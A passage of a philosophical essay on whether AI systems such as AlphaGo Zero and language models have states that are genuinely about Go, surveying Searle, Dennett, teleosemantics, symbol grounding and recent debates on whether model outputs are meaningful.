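The Chinese room argument took it for granted that computers manipulate symbols. In the 1990s Searle withdrew even this. A piece of wood has a certain mass whether or not anybody exists to weigh it, but it is a chair only because people use it or regard it as one. Searle calls features like being a chair observer-relative, and he argued that being a symbol is another. Inside a computer there are voltages, which become zeros and ones only when someone treats them that way. So just as a program's syntax isn't enough to give it a meaning, a machine's physics isn't enough to give it a syntax. Searle concluded that strong AI was not so much false as lacking a clear sense. (He later used the same reasoning to dismiss fears of superintelligent machines.)

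According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle's example was that some pattern of molecules in a wall matches the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. We can construct a similar match for Go by writing down the states that a wall passes through in an afternoon and pairing them one by one with the states of AlphaGo's computers during a game it won against Fan Hui. Under this pairing, the wall has run AlphaGo's program and won the game. If the pairing counts, anything complicated enough runs every program, and it means nothing to say that a brain or a computer runs a particular one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a similar argument in 1988.

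David Chalmers replied that running a program requires a specific causal structure. A program specifies what would follow from other inputs as well as what follows from the actual ones. If Fan Hui had put his tenth stone somewhere else, AlphaGo would have computed a reply to the new position. The pairing doesn't specify what the wall would have done in that case, so somebody would have to invent a new pairing after the event. A program also divides into parts that affect one another in set ways. Changing one number on the scratch paper in the Go room changes certain later numbers, but the molecules that the pairing picks out don't affect one another in this way. John Haugeland added that symbols must be things that some process can reliably write and later read, and random patterns in a wall don't meet this condition. Georges Rey objected that a property can be missing from physics without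 depending on observers. For example, physics doesn't define volcanoes, but a mountain can be a volcano without anyone regarding it as one.

These replies deal with the wall example, but they still allow more than one interpretation of some systems. Take a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high. If a high voltage means "true", the circuit computes "and", because its output is true only when both inputs are true. If a high voltage means "false", the same circuit computes "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are false. The circuit's causal structure is a fact about it and rules out nearly every reading, but not these two. Likewise, AlphaGo Zero's causal structure doesn't rule out the general's reading. So if the program's states are about Go, something else must make them so.

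### Consciousness as the source of aboutness

Searle thought that original intentionality came from consciousness. He didn't require a belief to be conscious all the time, since a sleeping Go player still believes that a group needs two separate internal spaces (two "eyes") to be safe from capture, but he did require that it could become conscious. His reason was that we always think of things in some particular way. A child can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same stuff. Searle held that facts about her behaviour or her neurons, considered apart from how things seem to her, don't settle which of these she wants.

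Terence Horgan defends a similar view under the name "phenomenal intentionality". He and John Tienson argued in *The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality* (2002) that thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about collections of undetached rabbit parts, even though any rabbit is also such a collection. On their view, the thought is about rabbits because of what it is like to have it. In *Original Intentionality Is Phenomenal Intentionality* (2013), Horgan argued that all original intentionality is of this phenomenal kind.

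This view answers the puzzle about the two games, at least for people. Ann knows whether she is adding numbers or lining up crosses because doing one is not like doing the other. If there is nothing it is like to be AlphaGo, then on this view its states are about neither Go nor a military campaign, except to the extent that players and generals use them that way. The same applies to a language model that writes "I am playing Go". Block notes that this view, if correct, would also rescue the Chinese room argument, since a system that isn't conscious would then understand nothing, however well organised it was.

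Aboutness may not need consciousness. A desert ant that has wandered a long way in search of food can walk straight back to its nest. If an experimenter moves it before it sets off, it walks the direction and distance that would have taken it home from where it was picked up, then searches for the nest there. Biologists explain this, without first settling whether ants are conscious, by saying that the ant keeps a record of where its nest is and that the record is now wrong. Searle could answer that the ant only behaves as if it had such a record, but the biologists' explanation is a good one, and it is hard to see what he would replace it with.

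Human expertise raises the same difficulty. A professional can see at a glance that a group is in trouble, but she can't become aware of the brain processes that let her see it. Searle held that such processes aren't about anything. His view is consistent, but it implies that the part of her skill most like AlphaGo's network isn't about Go either.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Daniel Dennett suspected that Searle had confused having a meaningful state with being aware of its meaning. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that most theories of belief and desire imply no necessary connection with conscious experience. It describes an exception, Eric Schwitzgebel's view that only a system with experiences is definitely a believer. Even on that view, an unconscious machine with the right dispositions would be a borderline case.

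Anyone who ties aboutness to consciousness also has to say which things could be conscious. Searle thought the brain's biology mattered, though he allowed that other materials might have the same causal powers. The neuroscientist Anil Seth develops this idea in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), arguing that what a brain does is harder to separate from what it is made of than software is from hardware. He also suggests that conscious experience is rooted in how living bodies keep themselves alive. Seth doubts that a chip could do everything a neuron does, because a neuron is a living cell with a metabolism. If he is right, replacing Lee Sedol's neurons one by one with perfect substitutes is harder than the thought experiment assumes, and perhaps impossible with silicon.

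Seth claims only that this view is more plausible than its rival. Some evidence favours the rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work on anaesthesia which suggests that people lose consciousness when the flow of information between parts of the brain breaks down, and a similar flow might be possible in a machine. But information flow in a brain is also a biological process, so the finding doesn't decide between the two views. To conclude that no silicon machine could have states about Go, we would need to accept both that consciousness requires life and that aboutness requires consciousness. The ant gives us reason to doubt the second claim, even if Seth is right about the first.

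### Predictive usefulness

On Dennett's account of aboutness, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent that has them, and there is no further question about whether it *really* does. *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we calculate what its circuits will do. From the design stance, we work through its program, assuming that it runs as designed. Both are hopeless in practice against a good program. From the intentional stance, we treat the computer as an agent that knows the rules and the position and wants to win, and ask what such an agent ought to do.

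John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, made a related proposal in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976). He called it legitimate to credit a machine with beliefs when the description expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person.

The stance can show that one description of AlphaGo is better than another. Near the end of games it was winning, AlphaGo often played moves that gave away points. These would be mistakes if it wanted the largest possible margin, but they could be expected if it only wanted to win. A safe win by half a point counted the same for AlphaGo as a win by twenty. We therefore cannot replace the desire to win with any other desire we like. A desire or belief also does not need its own line of code. Dennett recalled a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This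 fairly summarized how the program played, although nothing in the program stated it.

Searle would say that this is only as-if intentionality. Dennett replied that human intentionality is no different in kind. He asked readers to imagine freezing themselves inside a robot to live until the 25th century. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots for several hundred years without instructions, so it will need goals and plans its owner never thought of. If those goals are still only derived, because the owner built the robot to protect the owner's body, then ours are derived too, because natural selection shaped us in much the same way to preserve our genes. Dennett concluded that no intentionality is original in Searle's sense.

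The argument works against anyone who thinks that having a maker disqualifies a machine. It doesn't address Searle's own reason, which was that the robot isn't conscious. The two makers also differ in an obvious way, because the owner had purposes and natural selection has none. Dennett thought this difference supported his view, since it would mean that our purposes come from something without purposes.

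The usual objection to the intentional stance is that too many things pass its test of usefulness. Block reports that McCarthy credited even thermostats with intentional states, because they represent and control temperature. Searle pointed out that water flows downhill as if it were looking for the easiest way down, and said that if water has a mind then everything does. Dennett's answer to many such cases was that the stance is justified only when it lets us predict something we couldn't easily predict otherwise. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there, but we already knew that it wouldn't move. By this measure a thermostat scores very low and AlphaGo scores high.

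Block's imaginary lookup table, which stores a good move for every possible game of Go, is a harder case. It would be at least as easy to predict by treating it as a player who wants to win. If successful prediction is all there is to belief, the table has beliefs about Go, and that seems wrong. To exclude it, we have to look at how a system works inside. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) suggests a way to do this by treating whether AI systems have beliefs as a largely empirical question and discussing internal states that play the role of beliefs. But then whether a system has beliefs depends on those states rather than on our success at predicting it. According to *AI Wellbeing*, many theories that define belief by dispositions or by interpretation imply that even some fairly simple systems without language have beliefs. People who find this absurd can take it as an argument against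 those theories.

We also can't choose between the player's reading and the general's by their usefulness, because an observer who thinks the program wants to capture stones will predict the same outputs as one who thinks it wants to cut off enemy units. Dennett accepted results like this. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he described a drinks machine that enters a certain state when someone inserts an American quarter. Its owners move it to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight triggers the same state. At first we might say that the machine mistakes Panamanian coins for quarters, and after some years that it correctly detects Panamanian coins. Nothing inside it has changed, and Dennett saw no deeper fact about what the state was ever about. He held that the same is true of our own mental states, though it is easier to accept for a drinks machine.

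### A history of selection

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske tried to improve on other accounts of what a state is about by looking at its history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because hearts exist today thanks to the pumping they did in our ancestors. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains how teleosemantics extends this idea to representations. A state is about whatever its history gave it the function of indicating. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of a state in toads that flies trigger. Toads have this state because earlier toads with it caught more flies. A toad that snaps at a scrap of dark paper has made a mistake, because the state's function is to indicate something else. Other accounts have more trouble explaining why this counts as a mistake.

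Training can take the place of evolution for AlphaGo Zero. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared gap between the forecast v and the eventual result z. If the network gives a position a v of 0.2 and the player to move goes on to win, z is 1 and the squared gap is 0.64. A small change to the weights that raises v to 0.9 would reduce the squared gap to 0.01, and training favours such changes. The weights therefore have their current values partly because those values made v match the results of games. If some pattern of activity in the middle layers responds to groups with one liberty, and training strengthened it because this improved the forecasts, then on this theory its function is to indicate such groups. Experiments would be needed to show whether the network has such a pattern.

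The comparison with evolution isn't exact, because natural selection works on many variants, some of which leave more offspring, while training mostly adjusts a single set of weights. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) finds it unclear whether AI models undergo the relevant kind of selection, but points out that on some leading theories learning is enough. AlphaGo Zero's training involved both learning and some selection. At regular intervals, DeepMind had the newest version play 400 games against the best one so far, and adopted it only if it won more than 55%.

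Dretske was sceptical about most machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, because we do the adding by using them. But his reason was that they lack the right history, and his theory seems to allow an artificial system to acquire one by learning. The grids in AlphaGo Zero's input would still be about stones only because DeepMind decided so. Its forecasts, and whatever it uses to make them, might be about Go in their own right. Dretske could also give a more definite answer than Dennett about the general's copy, which would be about Go, at least at first, because its weights come from Go and nothing in their history involved supply routes.

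The best-known objection to teleosemantics comes from Donald Davidson, who in 1987 imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. This Swampman greets Davidson's friends and seems to know their names, but he has no history, so according to teleosemantics none of his states is about anything. In the parallel case for Go, a random number generator happens to produce AlphaGo Zero's 24 million weights. If each weight takes 32 bits, the chance of this is about one in 10 to the power of 231 million. A program with these weights would make the same forecasts, run the same search and beat Lee Sedol. It seems odd to say that AlphaGo Zero's states are about Go while the identical states of this program are about nothing.

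Millikan accepted that Swampman has no beliefs. Block makes this easier to believe by separating intelligence from intentionality. Whether a system is intelligent depends on what it can do from now on, so a brain that formed by chance in a swamp could be intelligent. Whether its states are about anything depends partly on its past. If the swamp brain were an exact copy of yours, it might go through the same process that in you is a thought about the sculptor Bernini, but its process would not be about Bernini, because no information about him has ever reached it. On this view, the accidental Go program would likewise play skillfully, but its states would not be about Go. This position is coherent, and it fits the distinction between skill and aboutness that we need anyway.

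But the position is less convincing for Go than for Bernini. Bernini is a particular man, and plausibly a thought can't be about him without some connection to him. Go is a structure of rules and positions, and the accidental program handles that structure as well as AlphaGo Zero does. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats Swampman as a serious challenge and concludes that a theory relying only on evolutionary history will also struggle with language models. It still holds that what a state represents depends partly on the state's function within a larger system.

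A further problem is saying exactly what a history selected. Toads snap at any small dark thing that moves, including flies. In a pond where nearly all such things are flies, a state that indicated flies and a state that indicated small dark moving things would have helped toads equally. AlphaGo Zero's z came from DeepMind's scoring software, which gave the right result for every game. Training alone therefore can't settle whether the function of its forecasts was to predict who wins at Go or what the software would report. The two small games raise the same problem. Two copies of a program that learned by self-play, one on noughts and crosses and one on Fifteen, would go through identical games, results and adjustments. Only facts outside the training, such as what the programmers had in mind, distinguish them. If those facts decide which game the program's states are about, its intentionality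 looks derived after all.

KataGo's network has treated some encircled groups as safe when they weren't. If the function of the relevant state is to indicate that a group is safe, the network was wrong. But if the state's function is only to indicate a pattern that went with safety in its training games, the network was right, because the pattern was there. We want to say that the network was wrong, but its training history fits both descriptions of the function.

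The question of what training selects for is more pressing for language models. In their first stage of training, they are scored only on how well they predict the next word. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that this stage selects for probable continuations of a text, which often happen to be sensible as well. Later training, in which people or other programs reward good answers, rejects unsuitable answers *because* they are unsuitable. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) similarly questions whether word prediction could give a model a function that involves the world, and discusses the suggestion that later training could. By this reasoning, LoGos has a better claim to states about Go than an ordinary language model does, because its training rewarded good moves as well as likely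 text.

Searle rejected the whole approach, arguing in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) that functions are observer-relative too. In his view, the heart moves blood whatever we value, but we call this its function only because we value survival. If he was right, a theory that explains aboutness by functions tacitly assumes an observer. Millikan can reply that by "function" she means only what explains why a thing is there. That explanation is a fact about the past and would be true even if nobody valued anything.

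### Doing without the distinction

All these accounts try to say when a system has aboutness of its own. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality altogether. Choi starts from the difference between memorising and knowing. A multiplication table has to grow with the number of sums it covers, whereas a short list of rules for multiplication can stay the same length and answer any number of new ones. Choi measures this with the ratio

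I = log N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce (outputs that don't help anyone to predict one another) and C is the length of its complete description. For a table, the ratio shrinks towards zero as the table grows. For the rules, it increases without limit as the numbers get longer, because C stays fixed. Choi says that a system *knows* a domain if its ratio increases in this way.

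For Choi, intentionality is just the existence of a fixed mechanism of this kind. Whether the mechanism is in a brain or a computer, and who put it there, make no difference, so Choi's account has no distinction between "original" and "derived" intentionality. An observer can detect the mechanism but doesn't create it. A wall has no such mechanism because it doesn't produce independent outputs in response to different inputs. Choi presents this account as an alternative to Searle's view, not as a refutation of Searle on his own terms. That description is right, because Searle would deny that he meant such a mechanism by "intentionality".

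The definition gives strange results for games. For chess, Choi measures the size of the domain by the size of the board. Noughts and crosses always has nine squares, so its domain can't grow, and strictly speaking nobody could know the game. AlphaGo Zero fails for the same reason, because it takes only 19-by-19 grids. KataGo can play on boards of several sizes, so it looks like a better candidate. Choi accepts that in practice a large enough domain is sufficient, and Go, with about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, is surely large enough. On this looser reading, AlphaGo Zero knows Go and Block's table doesn't, which is the result most people want.

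But the definition doesn't determine whether the program with the stored list is playing noughts and crosses or Fifteen. Choi holds that a mechanism has meaning only together with a domain that someone or something has specified, and that objections like Kripke's no longer arise once the domain is fixed. The general's and the player's copies of AlphaGo Zero have the same mechanism, so the difference between them must come from the domain. If the general and the player specify the domain, then what the program's states are about depends on what people use them for, which is how Searle defined derived intentionality.

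## Reference and grounding: Go stones compared with words

Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find only characters defined by other characters. Harnad (1990) used this example in *The symbol grounding problem* to ask how a machine's symbols could have a meaning of their own, not just one that people read into them. Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols to what they mean, beyond their relations to other symbols.

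Harnad, a psychologist, proposed to ground symbols from the bottom up. A system would first learn to sort things by how they look or sound, and the names of those categories would be its basic symbols. It could then learn other symbols by description. For example, if it already recognised horses and stripes, it could learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

Go stones may not need this kind of grounding. A dictionary can define "tree" without connecting the word to any actual tree, but the rules of Go fully specify what a stone is in the game. So a machine that can't mean anything by "tree" might still have states that are about stones.

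### Lyre's three kinds of grounding

Lyre bases his answer to whether AlphaGo plays Go on this difference between game pieces and words. In chess, a knight is a knight because players can tell it from the other pieces and because the rules give it a role. The word "tree" also has a role in grammar, but no rule of grammar determines that it refers to trees. Go stones are like knights and refer to nothing in the world. He concludes that functional role seems to supply everything essential to meaning within the game.

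Lyre thinks a program can acquire this kind of meaning by learning. DeepMind's earlier program DQN learned the video game Breakout, in which a player uses a racket to hit a ball at a wall and knock it down. DQN received only pixels and had never encountered a ball. But if some of its inner states pick out the pattern we call the ball and connect it with how it behaves, Lyre would credit DQN with the concept of a ball in the functional-role sense.

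He distinguishes three kinds of grounding, each of which comes in degrees:

- Functional-role grounding. A symbol gets its meaning from its part in a system of rules, as a knight does.
- Referential grounding. A symbol is connected to things outside the system, as "tree" is to trees.
- Social grounding. A symbol gets its meaning from a public practice in which people use it and correct one another.

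| System | Functional role | Reference | Social practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | at best | none | none |
| AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | yes | none | none |
| Google Translate and DeepL | yes | indirect | indirect |

The translation systems learned from large collections of texts in two languages. They have had no contact with trees, but the people who wrote the texts have, so some of the regularities in those texts reflect regularities in the world. Lyre calls this indirect grounding. His 2019 argument applies at least as well to later language models.

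He concludes that AlphaGo has the meanings that matter within the game, but that it doesn't play Go if Wittgenstein was right that a game needs a public practice. He is harder on Deep Blue, which he says doesn't really play chess because it only computed a huge "look-up tree". That seems unfair, since Deep Blue had to work out its answers during the game instead of retrieving stored ones, as Block's imaginary table does. His claim also fits badly with the functional-role meanings he grants Deep Blue elsewhere in the paper.

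The social column has a similar problem. Translation systems get indirect social grounding because members of a linguistic community wrote their training texts. But members of the community of Go players produced the 30 million positions from which AlphaGo first learned, so by the same reasoning AlphaGo should have some indirect social grounding too. Only AlphaGo Zero, which learned from no human games, should have none.

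### What a Go program has to represent

Although a Go stone refers to nothing, a state *about* a stone can refer to it. When Lee Sedol thinks that the black stone in the corner is in danger, his thought refers to that stone. The same distinction applies to AlphaGo. During the match in Seoul, a 1 in its input grid stood for a stone on a wooden board. If Aja Huang had entered one of Lee's moves at the wrong intersection, the grid would have misrepresented the board, and the program would have started responding to a position that was not the one being played.

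In self-play there is no wooden board for the grid to match. We could say that the grid *is* the board and its ones are the stones, just as two people who play by calling out coordinates need no physical stones. Lyre's claim works best in this case. Even here, a state in the network's middle layers that responds to groups in atari would be about the position in the computer's memory, which is outside the network. But that connection is easy to provide, because the program receives the whole position at every move.

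Winning also seems to need little reference to anything outside the game, since the rules define it. AlphaGo Zero predicts the result of the current game, which doesn't require it to represent prize money or disappointment. It has a grid for the opponent's stones and a search that considers the opponent's replies, but it evaluates those replies with its own network, whoever the opponent is. A human player might notice that her opponent is tired or always defends too early, but AlphaGo Zero can't, and it wins without doing so.

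Functional role and a simple link to the current position may be enough for a machine to have states about stones, liberties and winning. But recognizing that it is playing Go requires a state that refers to Go itself, as one activity among others, and a stone's role in the game doesn't provide one.

### Sensors and causal connections

Schank's program answered questions about a hamburger, but neither it nor the man in Searle's room had any way to find out what a hamburger is. Supporters of the robot reply agree with Searle about the room but think a computer with a body could learn. They would give it cameras, microphones, wheels and arms, and let it learn words as a child does, by seeing and handling things. A Go-playing robot of this kind would look at the board, place its own stones and remove the ones it captured.

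Searle answered that sensors only add more symbols. He imagined that the man in the room also receives strings of digits from a video camera and has rules for using them along with the Chinese characters. The man doesn't know where the digits come from, and he learns nothing about hamburgers from them. The woman in the Go room would understand no more if a camera above a real board produced her sheets of ones and zeros.

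According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor accepted in 1980 that running the right program isn't enough for having beliefs. But he held that a computer with the right causal connections to the world could have beliefs about it. A connection that runs through a man in the robot's head may well be the wrong kind, but it doesn't follow that every connection is. Nobody knew which connections were the right ones, and Fodor spent much of the next two decades trying to work that out.

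In 1991 Fodor revised his view, holding that a system runs a program only if its symbols cause their effects directly, with no person in between. On this view, the man in the room was never running the program, so his ignorance was irrelevant. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received. Fodor's view also has the awkward implication that the operator of Turing's paper machine wouldn't have been running the chess program either.

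Fodor's earlier answer is better. Searle's reply about the ticker tape depends on what the man notices, and the debate over the systems reply showed that what is true of him may not be true of the whole system. Searle also can't answer the robot example by having the man memorise everything, because a person can memorise a program but not a camera. But Fodor lacked an account of the right connections, and without one we can't tell which robots have them.

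Anyone who gives the robot reply concedes to Searle that a program alone isn't enough for understanding. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) says that a running program can be part of a system that understands, but not the whole of it. He distinguishes a test conducted only through written messages from a robotic test that also covers what we do with our senses and bodies. If understanding requires the abilities covered by the robotic test, strong AI is false. Harnad also insists that understanding a language means understanding it consciously, and he later argued that even a robot with grounded symbols might lack the feeling of understanding. So grounding could give a robot internal states that are about Go without giving it conscious understanding.

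### The octopus and the vectors

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the grounding problem to language models. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who talk through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and starts impersonating one of them. The impersonation works for small talk but fails when the other islander needs help to fight off a bear, because the octopus has never encountered the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, however large it is.

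The octopus could learn only from two people's conversation. Language models learn from a large part of what people have ever written, including advice about bears, so they can usually answer such a request sensibly. This removes the failure that made the story persuasive, but Bender and Koller could still say that the answers mean nothing to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2022 survey, about half of researchers in language processing thought a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

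Text seems to contain much of the world's structure. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study in which text-only models arranged colour words much as human vision arranges colours. In another study, researchers gave the language model GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a small grid world described in text. The model could then use direction words it hadn't seen examples of, even when the researchers rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. So the model had apparently learned how the directions relate to one another, not just a list of words. This is indirect grounding in Lyre's sense. A sceptic can object that a pattern of relations may fit more than one thing, as AlphaGo Zero's states could fit a game or a military campaign.

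In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière restate Harnad's question for language models, which compute with lists of numbers (vectors) rather than symbols that an engineer has defined. They separate five notions of grounding that people often confuse, including a link to the senses and a link to a speaker's intentions. They think the problem is really about reference, or what connects a vector to the thing it represents. They look for this connection in causal history and in what training selects for, and argue that models trained further on human feedback can have it. By contrast, Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, thinks this further training mostly controls a model's output and changes its internal representations little, so whatever grasp of meaning the model has must come from learning to predict text.

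### Whether a model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have those attitudes.
3. Therefore their outputs are meaningless.

They support the premise about intentions with ambiguous sentences. "She has been learning Go" is ambiguous, for instance, because Go is also a programming language. In their own example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her statement still seems false, even though her listeners could take "bat" in the sense that makes it true, so its meaning must depend on what she intended.

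They extend the point to all words. Any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker has to latch on to the conventions of one of them. She can do this without thinking about conventions, as long as she has a concept that corresponds to the word and a thought containing that concept explains why she says it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their premise about language models on how the models work. Software first cuts text into fragments, often smaller than words, and gives each a number. Engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, so they argue that nothing in the network indicates that its vectors stand for words. Since a language model is trained to predict fragments of text, any beliefs it had would be about which fragments tend to follow which. They add that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the writer means.

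The claim about "bat" is true only at the point where text enters the network. As Schüle explains, the network then changes each word's representation according to the words around it, so "play" in "the children play" ends up different from "play" in "theatrical play". A model would presumably likewise represent "Go" differently in a question about opening moves than in one about compiling code. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that these representations are still only vectors, open to many interpretations. But that reply raises the general problem of what gives any internal state its content, which arises for neurons too, rather than a special problem about ambiguity.

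Their point about training isn't decisive either, because a network's training task doesn't settle what states it develops to perform that task. The studies of colour and direction words suggest this, and researchers have also found signs of a board inside networks trained only on lists of moves.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen dispute the premise about intentions. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, yet she has said something false about Peano. They say she can refer to him because she picked up his name from a community that uses it for him. Language models also pick up words from text with a history of meaningful use, so their words could refer in the same way.

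Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Kripke's point that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, for example, is no longer referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if Lucy named an aardvark "Peano", she would acquire a new concept, which would explain how she used the name for her pet.

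But a language model can pass a similar test. If someone tells it that Napoleon is an aardvark, it will write about ants and not about Austerlitz, and some difference in its internal state must explain this. That looks much like what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Lucy. They would have to explain why her internal state counts as a concept and the model's doesn't, and they haven't yet done so by describing how models process text.

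Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever raised a more radical objection in 2021. They proposed that a system's word can refer to the main causal source of the information it received with that word in training, with no intentions required. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of people are called Muhammad, so the name may have no main source, and that if its main source is a famous boxer, a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. They also object that effects don't in general represent their causes, which is their stronger point and one that Fodor also faced.

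Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models with photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning although the copier intended nothing, and a model's output might similarly inherit its meaning from human texts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a copier preserves what an author meant, whereas a model produces new text. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but entirely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights, so the weights don't depend on what the words mean. But this case is hard to construct because people write about the world. If "tree" meant *fish*, they wouldn't keep writing that trees have leaves. To keep the texts the same, we would have to change the meanings of other words to compensate, and the new meanings would then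 have much the same structure as the old ones.

If the argument is sound, we still need to explain why a model's answers seem meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text, as someone might do with an ant's trail that happened to look like an English sentence. They call the result "ersatz" meaning and accept that people can learn from it. A beginner who asked a model about ladders could learn what a ladder is from a text that, strictly speaking, had no meaning. A drawback of this view is that a model could never be wrong about Go either. When LoGos labels a quiet move "atari", we would have to say that its output is false only on the reading we give it.

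Cappelen and Dever take the opposite approach in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from the observation that language models do things like answer questions and make suggestions, and they treat these descriptions as literally true. They then argue that answering implies knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and action implies intention. On this view, a model that correctly explains atari knows what atari is, whatever its inner workings. They reply to critics that models either have grounding or don't need it, and they leave consciousness out of their argument.

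Cappelen and Dever start from the claim that models answer questions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny this, since text that means nothing doesn't answer a question. Cappelen and Dever can fairly reply that we are more confident that models answer questions than we are of any theory about intentions. But Block's table would also seem to answer questions, so what we find inside a system can overrule the evidence of its behaviour. Cappelen and Dever could accept this, because they present their case as evidential.

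### Taking part in a practice

Even if a model's words refer, they may lack social grounding. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that only people decide whether a model's output is correct and are accountable for it, and that the output counts as a reason or evidence only if people treat it as such. A more capable model wouldn't change this, because having a commitment means holding a position in a practice, not having an ability. Someone with a commitment can be challenged and sanctioned, and bears the consequences of being wrong.

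Lyre was more optimistic. He expected a future system with fluent speech and indirect knowledge of the world could become a real part of the language community, and saw no convincing reason to deny it proper grounding. Current chatbots come close to what he described. If a Go student tells one that its suggested move is illegal, it can give a reason for the move or withdraw it, which looks like taking part in the practice. But nothing happens to the model if it is wrong, and Fenoglio would say that only the student is keeping track of who is right about what. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position. His argument counts against calling models full members of a practice, but not against saying that their words refer, since Lucy can refer to Peano even in a remark that nobody holds her to.

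### Images, tools and environments

Many language models now accept images and can identify a game of Go from a photograph of the board, so their word "Go" has a connection to boards that doesn't run through other words. Searle would call the image more ticker tape, and it does reach the network as numbers. Fodor could answer that light likewise reaches a brain as nerve signals. The connection may still be poor. van Duijn and colleagues report that models with vision have had trouble with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and that many such problems persist. These relations matter in Go, where placing a stone one point to the left can decide whether a group lives. Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

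Models can also use tools and act. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a model that deletes a file and then can't open it, which connects the words "delete" and "file" to something that happens. A model that plays Go through software can likewise find that a move is illegal or that a group has been captured. They think acting in this way weakens the octopus argument, but they note that the feedback mostly arrives as text and changes the model's weights only if someone uses it for further training. They know of no test of whether acting changes a model's representations.

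LoGos finds strong moves but often misapplies the word "atari". This suggests that the effect may depend on what the training rewards, since a reward for good moves doesn't directly require the model's use of "atari" to match the board.

### What could make "Go" mean Go

AlphaGo Zero has no word for Go, and none of its inputs or outputs functions as one. It is reliably connected to the current position and to the results of games, and its states may have the roles that stones, liberties and threats have in Go. This could be enough to make some of those states about stones, since a stone is little more than its role. But the program was trained only on Go, so its training did not require a state that distinguishes Go from chess or from a war. People can say that the whole program is about Go, but it contains no symbol that means Go.

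A language model uses the word "Go" in much the same contexts as people do. It can tell Go from chess and from the programming language, and it learned the word from writers who were referring to the game. If reference can be borrowed in the way Mandelkern and Linzen describe, "Go" in the model's output refers to the game, even if the model plays badly. Borrowing would also explain how LoGos can be wrong when it calls a move an atari, since the word keeps the meaning that players gave it. But LoGos lacks a dependable link between that word and the board. A human beginner acquires this link in her first few games, when someone says "atari" and she sees which of her stones is about to be captured.

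## Internal representation: what is found inside game-playing networks

Researchers can look inside a Go program for states about stones, liberties or ladders, because a computer can record every number the program's network calculates. They call the numbers between the input and the output *activations*. The most detailed studies are of networks for Othello and chess, though a few concern Go.

### Information, use and error

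A pattern of activations represents something, such as a group in atari, if it carries information about such groups, the network uses that information, and the pattern can be wrong. Jacqueline Harding proposed these conditions for language models in a 2023 paper, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets them out for neural networks.

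Information alone is easy to find. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a permissive concept of representation, on which a person's heart rate represents her excitement because the two vary together. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero's input grids already represent every atari on the board, since anyone can work out the liberties from the stones. The condition about use is stricter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that have no effect on later processing.

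A representation can be wrong, whereas a mere sign cannot. In an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without a fire is not a mistake. *Representation in large language models* would drop the requirement that a representation can be wrong. Harding included it because she wanted representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, and the paper objects that neither explains anything by itself. This may be right about explanation, but a false belief is still about something, so a test for aboutness should allow for error.

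### Othello from lists of moves

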